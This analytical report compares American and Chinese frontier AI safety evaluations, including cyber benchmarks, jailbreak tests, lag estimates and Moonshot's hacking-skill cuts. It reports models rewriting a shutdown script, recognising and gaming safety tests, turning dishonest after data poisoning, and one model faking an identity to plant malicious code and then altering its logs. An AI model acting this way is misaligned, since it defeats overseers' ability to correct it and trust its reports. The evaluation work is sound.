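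In CAISI's tests later in 2025, the gap was much wider: GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40%. This is partly because CAISI tested stronger American models. The Shanghai laboratory finished testing before GPT-5 came out, and it tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4 but not the more powerful Opus 4, which CAISI used. The near-tie therefore shows that DeepSeek had caught up with mid-range American models, which is consistent with CAISI's finding that it trailed the best ones.

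None of the models solved many hard problems. Shanghai AI Laboratory counted 90 solved tasks across all its runs, and the fastest human team had solved nearly all of them in under 11 minutes. One exception had taken humans 132 minutes. The model's first submission was correct in 83 of the 90 cases. When its first answer was wrong, the model rarely found the right one.

The laboratory calculated each model's safety score by subtracting its success rate on these tasks from one, so a model that solves 25% of them scores 0.75 and one that solves none scores a perfect 1. It then plotted safety against general capability, found that more capable models had lower safety scores, and concluded that there may be an inherent trade-off. But the formula makes that result almost inevitable because it counts skill at hacking as a lack of safety. It doesn't measure how well a developer prevents misuse, so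 o4-mini's low safety score is no evidence that OpenAI safeguarded it poorly.

A harder set of tests, PACEbench, checks whether a model can carry out a more realistic attack, with several computers, uncertain targets and working defences. Researchers from the Shanghai laboratory and two other Chinese institutions tried it on seven frontier models. Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #24*, that the models could exploit some simple flaws but did much worse against several machines, and that none got past real defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded in 2025 that AI did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could complete an attack on a simulated company network, though the network had no defenders.

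### The February 2026 update

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the combined area of biology and chemistry. Five of the 13 models they tested were American: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The eight Chinese models came from six developers, including Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), but not DeepSeek.

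The American models were recent. The version of GPT-5.2 dates from 11 December 2025, and the laboratory finished testing on 31 January 2026. Anthropic had by then extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but the sample still included Claude. American restrictions may make such tests harder or more expensive, but had not stopped them.

Reasoning models had become much better at persuasion since the first report. The researchers measured this by having one model try to change another's opinion. They also trained a model to resist manipulation, which reduced the shifts in its opinions by up to 62% without making it less capable in general.

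The work on deception was about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a small amount of bad data becomes dishonest in unrelated areas. Contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to cause it. Removing some of the bad examples improved honesty only slightly, so Liu and colleagues advised developers to keep the share of bad data as low as possible. This matters for companies in any country that train models on user feedback or on material they haven't checked.

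The update also examined agents that change over time by storing memories and building their own tools. Some learned unsafe shortcuts this way, and telling them to be careful gave only superficial protection. Agents that spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, didn't appear to become less safe. For self-replication, the update added a scenario in which the agent was constantly threatened with shutdown.

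The cyber offence research expanded PACEbench to 32 test environments and tested a way to automate both attack and defence, in which one model attacks a system, another repairs the flaws it exposes, and the cycle repeats. This raised the share of flaws that the models repaired. An American company could copy the technique from the paper without contacting the laboratory.

### Concordia AI's risk index

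Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform takes safeguards into account, so it gives a very different view of the American models. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, it gives a model a capability score for dangerous knowledge and skills and a safety score for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks or answering honestly. The risk index combines the two scores and is highest for models that are both capable and poorly protected, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can have a lower index than a weaker one that answers any request.

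Concordia AI's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in all four areas. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking test, some of the same companies' models had ranked among the least safe. Both findings can be true because the laboratory measured only what the models could do, while Concordia AI also measured what they would refuse.

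The trends for other companies didn't follow national lines:

| Model family | Country | Trend over the year to the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | US | Stable and low in all four areas |
| Grok | US | Sharp rise in loss-of-control risk |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | China | Early peak, then a fall in cyber, biological and chemical risk |
| MiniMax | China | The same early peak and fall |
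| Hunyuan | China | Steep rise in biological risk |

Concordia AI also tracked the highest risk index any model had reached so far. Over the year, this maximum rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry. These figures describe the worst model available rather than the typical one, because a running maximum can never fall and a single careless developer can raise it. For misuse, the worst model may be the one that matters, because an attacker can choose which model to use.

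Concordia AI tested resistance to jailbreaks with StrongReject, which uses 31 methods of getting around a model's refusals. Scores are out of 100, and higher scores mean better protection. Forty percent of the models scored above 80 and a fifth scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80. CAISI's September 2025 jailbreak test similarly found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 did far worse than the American models. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to flatter American companies, so its findings make CAISI's result more believable.

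The biology results show why the index needs both scores. American models were among the most capable. OpenAI's o4-mini was one of four models that beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of two that beat them at planning cloning experiments. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on questions about DNA and protein sequences, close to the human score of 79. GPT and Claude models still had low risk indices, while many other models would answer dangerous questions. On SOSBench-Bio, a set of harmful biology requests, only 15% of all models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused less than 20%.

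On average, open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones, but they did notably worse in biology. Reasoning models were far more capable than standard ones but no safer. Most models did poorly on MASK, a test of honesty that Concordia AI treats as an early warning of loss of control. Only four scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50.

The best Cybench score on the platform rose from 25% to 40% during the year. CAISI's figure for GPT-5 was much higher, so raw scores from different reports shouldn't be compared, even when the tests have the same name.

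The next results were less reassuring. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching version 2.0 of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may account for some of the rise in the indices, but a rise is consistent with the jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI recorded that spring.

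### An American model as a yardstick for DeepSeek

In November 2026, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, a more detailed study of a single Chinese model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the study. According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no say in the tests or the conclusions. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor and with two other Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and one American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

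A Chinese evaluator paid by DeepSeek found that the DeepSeek model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested: cyber offence, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only American model in the comparison, and the only closed one. CAISI, an American government body, had also concluded that the April version of DeepSeek's model trailed the leading models.

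Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 could help people find and exploit security flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it did better than human baselines on some tests, and it could make tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting easier for people with little expertise. It was much more reluctant than its predecessor to persuade people on harmful topics, but clearly less reluctant than the other models. Its attempts at covert manipulation had also become easier to spot.

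The study also tests whether a model resists being shut down, which CAISI's first five reports did not. V4 Pro 0813 rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without external filters and in 12% with them. Concordia AI warned that models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so the figures may not predict what they would do in real use.

Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External filters raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the filters on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. Concordia AI concluded that a less capable model isn't necessarily less risky to deploy.

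### What CAICT has tested

CAICT published a report on AI safety on 24 November 2025, together with an evaluation of coding models. The evaluation included no Western models. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT tested 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

CAICT openly reported the Chinese models' weaknesses. When people without expertise asked for attack code, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to get around their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. CAISI had criticised DeepSeek's safeguards two months earlier, and CAICT, which is part of a Chinese ministry, found similar problems in models from DeepSeek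 and two of its Chinese competitors.

The same report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. Within a year, Hu Naying, an official at CAICT's AI institute, described something close to it in the Xinhua commentary *AI越界警示* (roughly, "a warning about AI overstepping its bounds", 2026). Hu discussed recent disclosures by companies and research organisations that some models had left their test environments and entered real systems. One had invented an identity to try to get malicious code into an open-source project, and altered its activity records when people questioned it.

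CAICT ran its own tests to reproduce such behaviour and found that some frontier models, under specific conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. The commentary doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether any were American. It also doesn't report how many models did this, how often they did it, or any scores that another laboratory could check.

Hu did not exaggerate the incidents. In the commentary, which Xinhua republished from its own daily newspaper on 28 October, Hu explained that they don't prove AI is generally out of control or has a will of its own. Hu also noted that some of the tests ran without the protections ordinary customers get, so their results don't translate directly into everyday risk.

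Neither CAICT publication is a counterpart to CAISI's reports, which name a foreign company's model, give its scores and compare it with domestic ones. The closest Chinese studies are from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution, but they are research papers that cover many developers at once and do not include the Chinese government's opinion of GPT or Claude.

### Different purposes, different tone

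CAISI's reports focus on competition, measuring how far a Chinese model trails the American frontier. The Shanghai reports assess whether any model is close to causing severe harm, and their zones would work the same way if every model in the sample came from one country. The project's web page, AI45Lab, states the aim as helping teams assess and prioritise risks consistently. Readers can still compare countries using the scores, as in the Cybench table above, but they have to add each model's country themselves.

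Concordia AI compares companies and types of model. In its first report, the two safest model families, GPT and Claude, were both American, while the families with sharply rising risk included the American Grok and the Chinese Hunyuan. CAISI and Concordia AI both found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models harder to misuse. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented CAISI's first evaluation as a victory for one country, but no official did the same with Concordia AI's report. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, was among the outlets that covered Concordia AI's platform.

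The Shanghai reports are cooperative in tone. Shanghai AI Laboratory called AI safety "a global public good" and urged developers to work together, and Liu and colleagues repeated the appeal in 2026. The laboratory also used foreign tools and ideas. It ran its agent tests on Inspect, free software from UK AISI, and took its distinction between AI that helps a human attacker and AI that attacks by itself from Google. Knowledge of testing methods was already spreading between countries without any agreement between governments.

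Ambition also plays a part. The laboratory described its method as "industry-leading". In the Xinhua commentary, Hu wanted China to use technical skill and evidence from evaluations to gain influence over international rules, and also to explore joint testing with other countries. A polite tone may therefore serve national interests just as CAISI's talk of an American lead does, but for a different audience.

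The language of these publications gives some idea of that audience. Both Shanghai reports and Concordia AI's study of DeepSeek are in English, so American engineers can read them without a translator, and Chinese officials may not be the main readers. Hu's commentary appeared in Chinese in a state newspaper, which suits a warning to domestic companies and regulators. CAISI publishes in English for American businesses, but many Chinese engineers can easily read its reports.

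Concordia AI also explains its work in person. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) relayed a Politico report that a delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. The Americans especially wanted to know whether China would slow AI development if the US did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Benchmark scores can't show whether China would slow down, and they are only indirect evidence of how seriously its companies take the risks.

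These studies aren't typical of Chinese testing. According to CAICT's 2025 report, foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values. CAISI's censorship tests also covered political content. An answer that follows the party's line could count in a model's favour in China and against it in the US. The two countries' testers are much closer to agreeing on what a bad result looks like for hacking, biological weapons and resistance to shutdown.

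## How far can the other side trust and use what is published?

Chinese engineers can check much of what CAISI publishes about their models, because they have the same weights and can download many of the same tests. They have to trust CAISI more when it uses private questions, or when it combines hundreds of results into one figure such as an eight-month lag.

### From test scores to months

CAISI's lag estimate rests on the item response formula for the probability p that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ:

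p = σ(θ − δ)

The logistic function is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap between their abilities. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point gap means ten times the odds, so a gap of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400).

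CAISI's scores put GPT-5.5 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task 30% of the time, its odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Fourteen times that is about 6, so GPT-5.5 should solve the task about 86% of the time. If V4 Pro solves an easier task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 56 percentage points on the hard task but only nine on the easy one.

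CAISI didn't run every benchmark on every model. Its May 2026 scale combined 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including some older benchmarks that it no longer ran on new models. The method can still put all the models on one scale if enough of them were tested on both old and new benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab, in a textbook on measuring AI, warns that the missing scores aren't random, because newer models tend to be more capable. Newer models also tend to be tested on harder benchmarks, so a plain average would make them look weaker than they are.

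To express the gap in ability in months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. As it explained in July, it then keeps only frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. It starts with OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason before answering, and fits a straight line to each country's scores by least squares. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which was about eight months in May. V4 Pro's own score implied a similar lag, since it was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

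A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve, so it can shrink while the difference in skill stays the same. GPT-5 was near V4 Pro's level in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 460 points higher the following April, so the American frontier rose by roughly 57 points a month. If it had risen twice as fast, the same 460 points would have been a lag of only four months.

CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, or about two weeks at that pace. The margin accounts for chance variation in the results but not for the choice of tests, which can change the estimate by months.

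### How the choice of tests changes the answer

GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by an average of about three points on the five public science and mathematics tests that CAISI gave both models, and by about 35 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Readers could therefore use CAISI's figures to describe V4 Pro as nearly level with GPT-5.5 or far behind it, depending on which tests they cite.

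Some of the contrast arises because V4 Pro scored about 96% on the mathematics tests, so no rival could have led it by more than about four points. The science results are harder to explain this way. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level problems, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 74%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem were only 1.3 times V4 Pro's. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the ratio is about five. Both ratios should be lower than 14, because every benchmark includes some tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail. But 1.3 is so low that a single ability score probably describes performance on these science questions badly.

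Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, lists this caveat to the formula, that there may be more than one kind of ability. It also explains that the formula's assumptions can be tested with AI because a tester can give a model the same question hundreds of times and measure how often it succeeds, whereas a student answers an exam question once. CAISI chose the formula for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance" but didn't include figures for how well it predicts, though in May it promised a fuller account of the method.

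CAISI also gave equal weight to each of five fields, then weighted the tests within each field equally. V4 Pro took one test of abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2, and three of mathematics, so its ARC-AGI-2 result counted about as much as its three mathematics results combined. In a simple average, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by about 14 points if all nine tests count equally, but by about 20 if all five fields do. CAISI's rule is sensible because it stops three similar mathematics tests from outweighing one test of hacking. Still, a tester who cared more about exam-style knowledge would probably have reported a shorter lag.

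The estimate for GLM-5.2 also depended on which tests CAISI used. Z.ai's model came out about two months after V4 Pro, but CAISI matched it to GPT-5.2, which was four months newer than GPT-5. Yet the two Chinese models scored within about two points of each other on each of the seven tests outside cybersecurity given to both. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking, which explains some of its higher rating. CAISI had also stopped using ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests. The change of tests, as well as Chinese progress, may therefore have helped reduce the estimated lag from eight months to six.

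### Disputes over method

Nobody outside CAISI can check a result from PortBench, which CAISI keeps private to prevent memorised answers. In May, CAISI planned to publish a detailed description of it. Other benchmarks also provide evidence for a wide gap. GPT-5.5's largest lead was on the hacking challenges, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark built from a training platform at Arizona State University. DeepSeek could run these itself, and has good reason to, since CAISI estimated part of V4 Pro's score. The ARC-AGI-2 questions belong to a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation.

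A tester could also favour its own country by choosing tests that suit its models. CAISI says it committed to its list before seeing any results. Outsiders can't verify that, but they can see whether the list changes between reports. In July, CAISI kept eight of the nine benchmarks from May and replaced ARC-AGI-2 with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. V4 Pro had done badly on ARC-AGI-2, so CAISI would have had little reason to drop that test if it wanted to make Chinese models look bad.

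CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with the filters off, because filters cause refusals and it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. That is the right comparison for a Chinese developer who wants to know how far its model's skills trail, but a poor guide to what an attacker can do with the public American models, which have the filters on. CAISI then tested safeguards with the filters on, so the report shows the American models at full strength in one part and with full protection in another, although the public versions don't offer both.

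CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores. CAISI attributed this to its instructions to the model, its agent software and its token limit. Using the same simple agent for every model makes the comparison even, but it may lower the score of a model that its developer trained to work with other tools.

The token limit applies to a weighted sum. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each new token it reads counts as 23% of a token, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 2%. If an agent writes 500,000 tokens and reads a million new ones, and rereading brings its total input to ten million, it has used 500,000 + 230,000 + 200,000, or 930,000 of the million tokens that CAISI allows for a hacking challenge. With these details, a Chinese laboratory can recreate the limit and test whether a larger one would narrow the gap.

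CAISI's cost comparison between DeepSeek's V4 Pro and American models is narrow. Only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, met CAISI's criteria for similar skill and price. CAISI left out PortBench because its method for comparing costs can't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems. It also counted only the tasks that both models solved, although businesses pay for failed attempts too. A company that runs V4 Pro on its own computers pays for hardware instead of paying DeepSeek's list prices. V4 Pro was still cheaper on most of the tests, and CAISI, as a US government body, had no obvious reason to exaggerate a Chinese model's cost advantage.

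Other comparisons have found much smaller gaps. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found little difference between the best American and Chinese models on public leaderboards. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. CAISI explained DeepSeek's flattering results by pointing out that V4 Pro did worse on tests DeepSeek hadn't reported, including non-public ones, and the same explanation applies here.

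A 3% gap and an eight-month lag can both be true, since GPT-5.5 led by an average of about three points on the public science and mathematics tests. Percentage gaps are also unreliable on rating scales, because the zero point is arbitrary. V4 Pro's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 20%, but each model's odds of solving any task would stay the same.

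### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests are useful only if models behave in them as they do in ordinary use, and models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes experiments by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The laboratory used a test developed by Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation.

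Within a few months, the Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, to nearly the level of American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% for evaluation awareness, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

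A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Constantin reported that several Chinese models do change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, was more cautious in Chow's article, warning that developers' tests might not reflect how a model behaves after release.

Capability scores are less exposed to this problem than safety scores. A model that recognises PortBench still has to write a program that works, so awareness alone won't raise its score, though it could deliberately do badly. Refusals are easier to distort. A model might refuse a malicious request because it suspects a safety test, or build an attack because it takes the task for a harmless exercise. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests and none of the attack-building tasks, but CAISI's results can't show whether it would respond the same way to a real criminal.

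Test recognition may distort Chinese studies of American models more than American studies of Chinese models, because American models were still better at recognising tests. A pass by Claude on one of Shanghai AI Laboratory's honesty tests is weaker evidence of honesty than a pass by a model that rarely notices it is being tested.

### Weak points in the Chinese studies

Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, has some careless errors. One sentence names DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral among the model families covered, but the list of tested models includes none of them. That sentence was probably left over from the 2025 edition, which did cover all three, so the list is the better guide to what was tested.

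The list classes Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 as standard models, although Google and xAI both present them as reasoning models. This matters because one of the main findings is that reasoning models have become much better at persuasion. The persuasion tests also covered only ten of the 13 listed models.

The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 hacking scores are rougher than CAISI's. The laboratory gave models only one attempt at each of 40 tasks, so a score of 25% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. It also limited them to 30 messages per task, while CAISI allowed 300 on ExploitBench, a different test. The 30-message limit can stop a model before it finishes a long attack, so the laboratory's scores are better read as a minimum estimate of the models' ability.

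CAISI's error margins are smaller, but they may be too small. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report, with a margin of only 0.9 points, but 24% in CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. Unexplained differences in set-up can evidently change a score by more than the stated margin. The two bodies updated the joint assessment on 12 August and gave the date but did not list the changes, whereas the Shanghai report has a change log.

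The Shanghai researchers named the exact version of GPT-5.2 they tested, so OpenAI could repeat the work on the same model. Outsiders can do so only while OpenAI keeps offering that version, but anyone who has saved the weights of GLM-5.2 can test the same model years from now.

Shared software also makes it easier for each side to repeat the other's tests. CAISI runs its agent tests on Inspect, free software from UK AISI that Shanghai AI Laboratory used in 2025. Where the tasks are public, either side can run the other's tests without building a new system.

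### What a developer can learn from a report

CAISI publishes scores, types of failure and most of its settings. It withholds attack prompts, biology questions and the contents of its private tests. How much a developer can fix depends on which of these it needs:

| Subject | What CAISI published | What it withheld | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | Scores, stages of attack, message limit; the tasks are already public | Very little | Rerun the test, add a filter and check that it works |
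| Openly malicious cyber requests | Topics and refusal rates | The 30 requests and the best jailbreak | Write similar requests and try well-known jailbreaks |
| Hijacking | Routes of attack and success rates | The text of the attacks | Collect public attacks and build an automated search for new ones |
| Biology | How often and in how much detail the model answered | The questions and scoring guides | Strengthen refusals in general, then test with its own questions |
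| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | Type of task and score | The programs and hidden checks | Train the model on similar work |

ExploitBench is the most useful to a safety team. It awards up to 16 flags for progress on each security flaw, from reproducing a crash to running any program on the target. UK AISI and CAISI published the number of tasks on which Kimi K3 reached each main stage. Moonshot could therefore see how far its model got, and that its safeguards had never intervened. The company could add a filter and rerun the tasks to see whether the model now stopped. Deciding what to block would be the hard part, because security engineers also build attacks to test their own systems.

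CAISI revealed less about hijacking, but its method is clear enough to copy. It combined four malicious tasks with three routes into the simulated office (emails, calendar entries and documents). For each combination, it tested 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured how often the most effective one succeeded on another set, which imitates an attacker who practises first. The automated attack system is harder to reproduce, since CAISI reported how often its attacks succeeded but didn't describe them.

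The biology results are the least useful for fixing the model. Z.ai can see that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive questions than American models, but not which ones. CAISI used other AI models to judge whether an answer complied with the request, and measured detail by counting relevant keywords. Without the questions and the keyword lists, Z.ai can't tell whether its model gave away something dangerous or merely discussed a sensitive subject at length.

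Evaluators have good reasons to withhold this material. A working jailbreak helps attackers as much as developers, and a list of sensitive biology questions could show someone what to look for. Also, if Z.ai had the 30 malicious requests, it could train a model to refuse those and little else, and the model would score better on the next test without being safer.

Any repair by Z.ai would apply only to its next version or its own online service. Copies of the old weights would stay as they were. A business already running GLM-5.2 might therefore benefit more from the report than Z.ai would, because the business could add its own filters without waiting for a new model.

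### Filling gaps in the developers' own reports

Foreign tests add the most where a developer has published nothing, as with GLM-5.2's cyber skills, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. CAISI gave Z.ai's customers, including those in China, figures on these subjects that they couldn't get from the company.

Such gaps are common. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relayed a Reuters story about a count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm found published safety results for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only nine models had results available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

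The count doesn't show that the companies failed to test their models, since they may have done so privately. It also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, and it goes back to 2021, when far fewer people used these systems. A count of the nine companies' leading models from the past year would be more informative. But when a company keeps its test results private, however careful the tests, its customers have to guess at them. Results were available at or before launch in only nine cases, so early users almost never had any to consult.

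### Why a rival's result can be believed

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Listeners should give such a claim little weight when the speaker gains from being believed. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark that American AI dominates is close to cheap talk for a Chinese audience, because an American official would want to say it even if it were false.

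A claim that others can check is credible even to someone who distrusts the US government. If UK AISI and CAISI publish a score of 32% for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, Moonshot can run the same 41 tasks on the same model. So can a university in Singapore or a rival company in Beijing, now that the weights are public. A false score would embarrass the testers and make people doubt their next report.

This protection was weaker on the day the assessment came out, because Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights. It is also weaker for private tests such as PortBench, which Z.ai can't rerun. But Z.ai can check CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 on public tests and use their accuracy to judge how far to trust the private ones. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks, so a faulty set-up is less likely to explain bad results elsewhere.

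Other testers have already done some of this checking. UK AISI ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, including narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. A sceptical Chinese reader might discount those results because the UK is a close American partner. Concordia AI's finding that DeepSeek's August model trailed the best models should carry more weight with that reader, since Concordia is in Beijing and DeepSeek paid for the study.

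Chinese results on closed American models are harder to confirm. OpenAI can check what Shanghai AI Laboratory reported about GPT-5.2, but it has an interest in disputing a bad score. Independent testers can repeat the public tests through OpenAI's service, but their results may differ if OpenAI has changed a filter since the original test.

In theory, companies should also find it hard to withhold their test results. If customers assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing, companies with good results will publish them, then those with average results, until only the worst stay silent. Judging by the SemiAnalysis count, this hasn't happened among Chinese developers. Customers may care more about skill and price, or they may not know which companies have tested their models. A foreign evaluation avoids this problem because it doesn't need the developer to volunteer anything.

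Checkable claims can still mislead by omission. CAISI reported no costs for GLM-5.2, so Z.ai could confirm every public score in the report and still not know how its model compares on price. A Chinese company that wants the missing results has to run the tests itself, which it can do for its own model but only partly for the American ones.

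## Have developers or regulators changed anything after being tested by the other side?

The clearest change after an American evaluation came from Moonshot AI. In October 2026, three months after CAISI and UK AISI had tested Kimi K3, the company removed hacking material from the training of the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing is consistent with the evaluation having influenced Moonshot, but the company had several other reasons to act, and detailed accounts of its decision don't mention the evaluation.

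In this case and the others, three claims need separate evidence. A developer has noticed a result if it mentions or replies to it. It has used the result if it repeats the test, adopts the benchmark or works on the reported weakness. The result caused a change only if the developer would have acted differently without it.

### What Moonshot changed

At first, Moonshot changed nothing. The two institutes reported on 23 July that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. According to the news site Forkast, Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had already set.

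Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October, is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards successful attempts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at exploiting security flaws as this training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it that skill. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

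Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model receives the source code, a short hint and a working copy of the program with its defences on. It has three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

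The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and even that effect is uncertain because the test may be very small. Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The smallest test that could produce all four percentages has 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 19, 17, 7 and 18. If that is the real size, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts, a difference that could easily be chance. The same percentages on a test several times larger would be much better evidence that the cuts had an effect.

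Outside testers also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 41% on its Cyber Index and K3.1 Pro 64%. On another of the firm's security tests, the score rose from 58% to 95%. The cuts may still have worked, since the model might have scored even higher without them.

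Moonshot said it was trying not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to the Reuters story *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). Maier adds that, by Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that defenders need capable open models, for example to check old software that rarely gets a security review.

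Reducing a skill makes more sense for an open-weight model than adding refusals, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Restoring a missing skill would probably take suitable hacking data and far more computing power. The model is also too large to run on an ordinary computer, though a criminal could rent servers to run it. Its weights appeared on 5 November and take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, according to a report on a Chinese technology site (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

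### Did the July evaluation influence Moonshot?

Moonshot almost certainly noticed the evaluation, because two governments published it a week after the model's launch and the press covered it. But this is an inference, since neither Maier's summary of the company's cybersecurity section nor Baptista's story mentions CAISI or UK AISI. Moonshot may have discussed the evaluation elsewhere.

There is little sign that Moonshot used the result. Its internal test differs from ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine that the two institutes had run, and the scores aren't comparable. Kimi K3 ran code of the attacker's choice in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks but in a third of Moonshot's. ExploitBench also gives partial credit, while Moonshot counts only complete attacks. Even using ExploitBench wouldn't have shown that Moonshot was responding to the institutes, because the benchmark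 was already public and Anthropic has also described it in its own security research.

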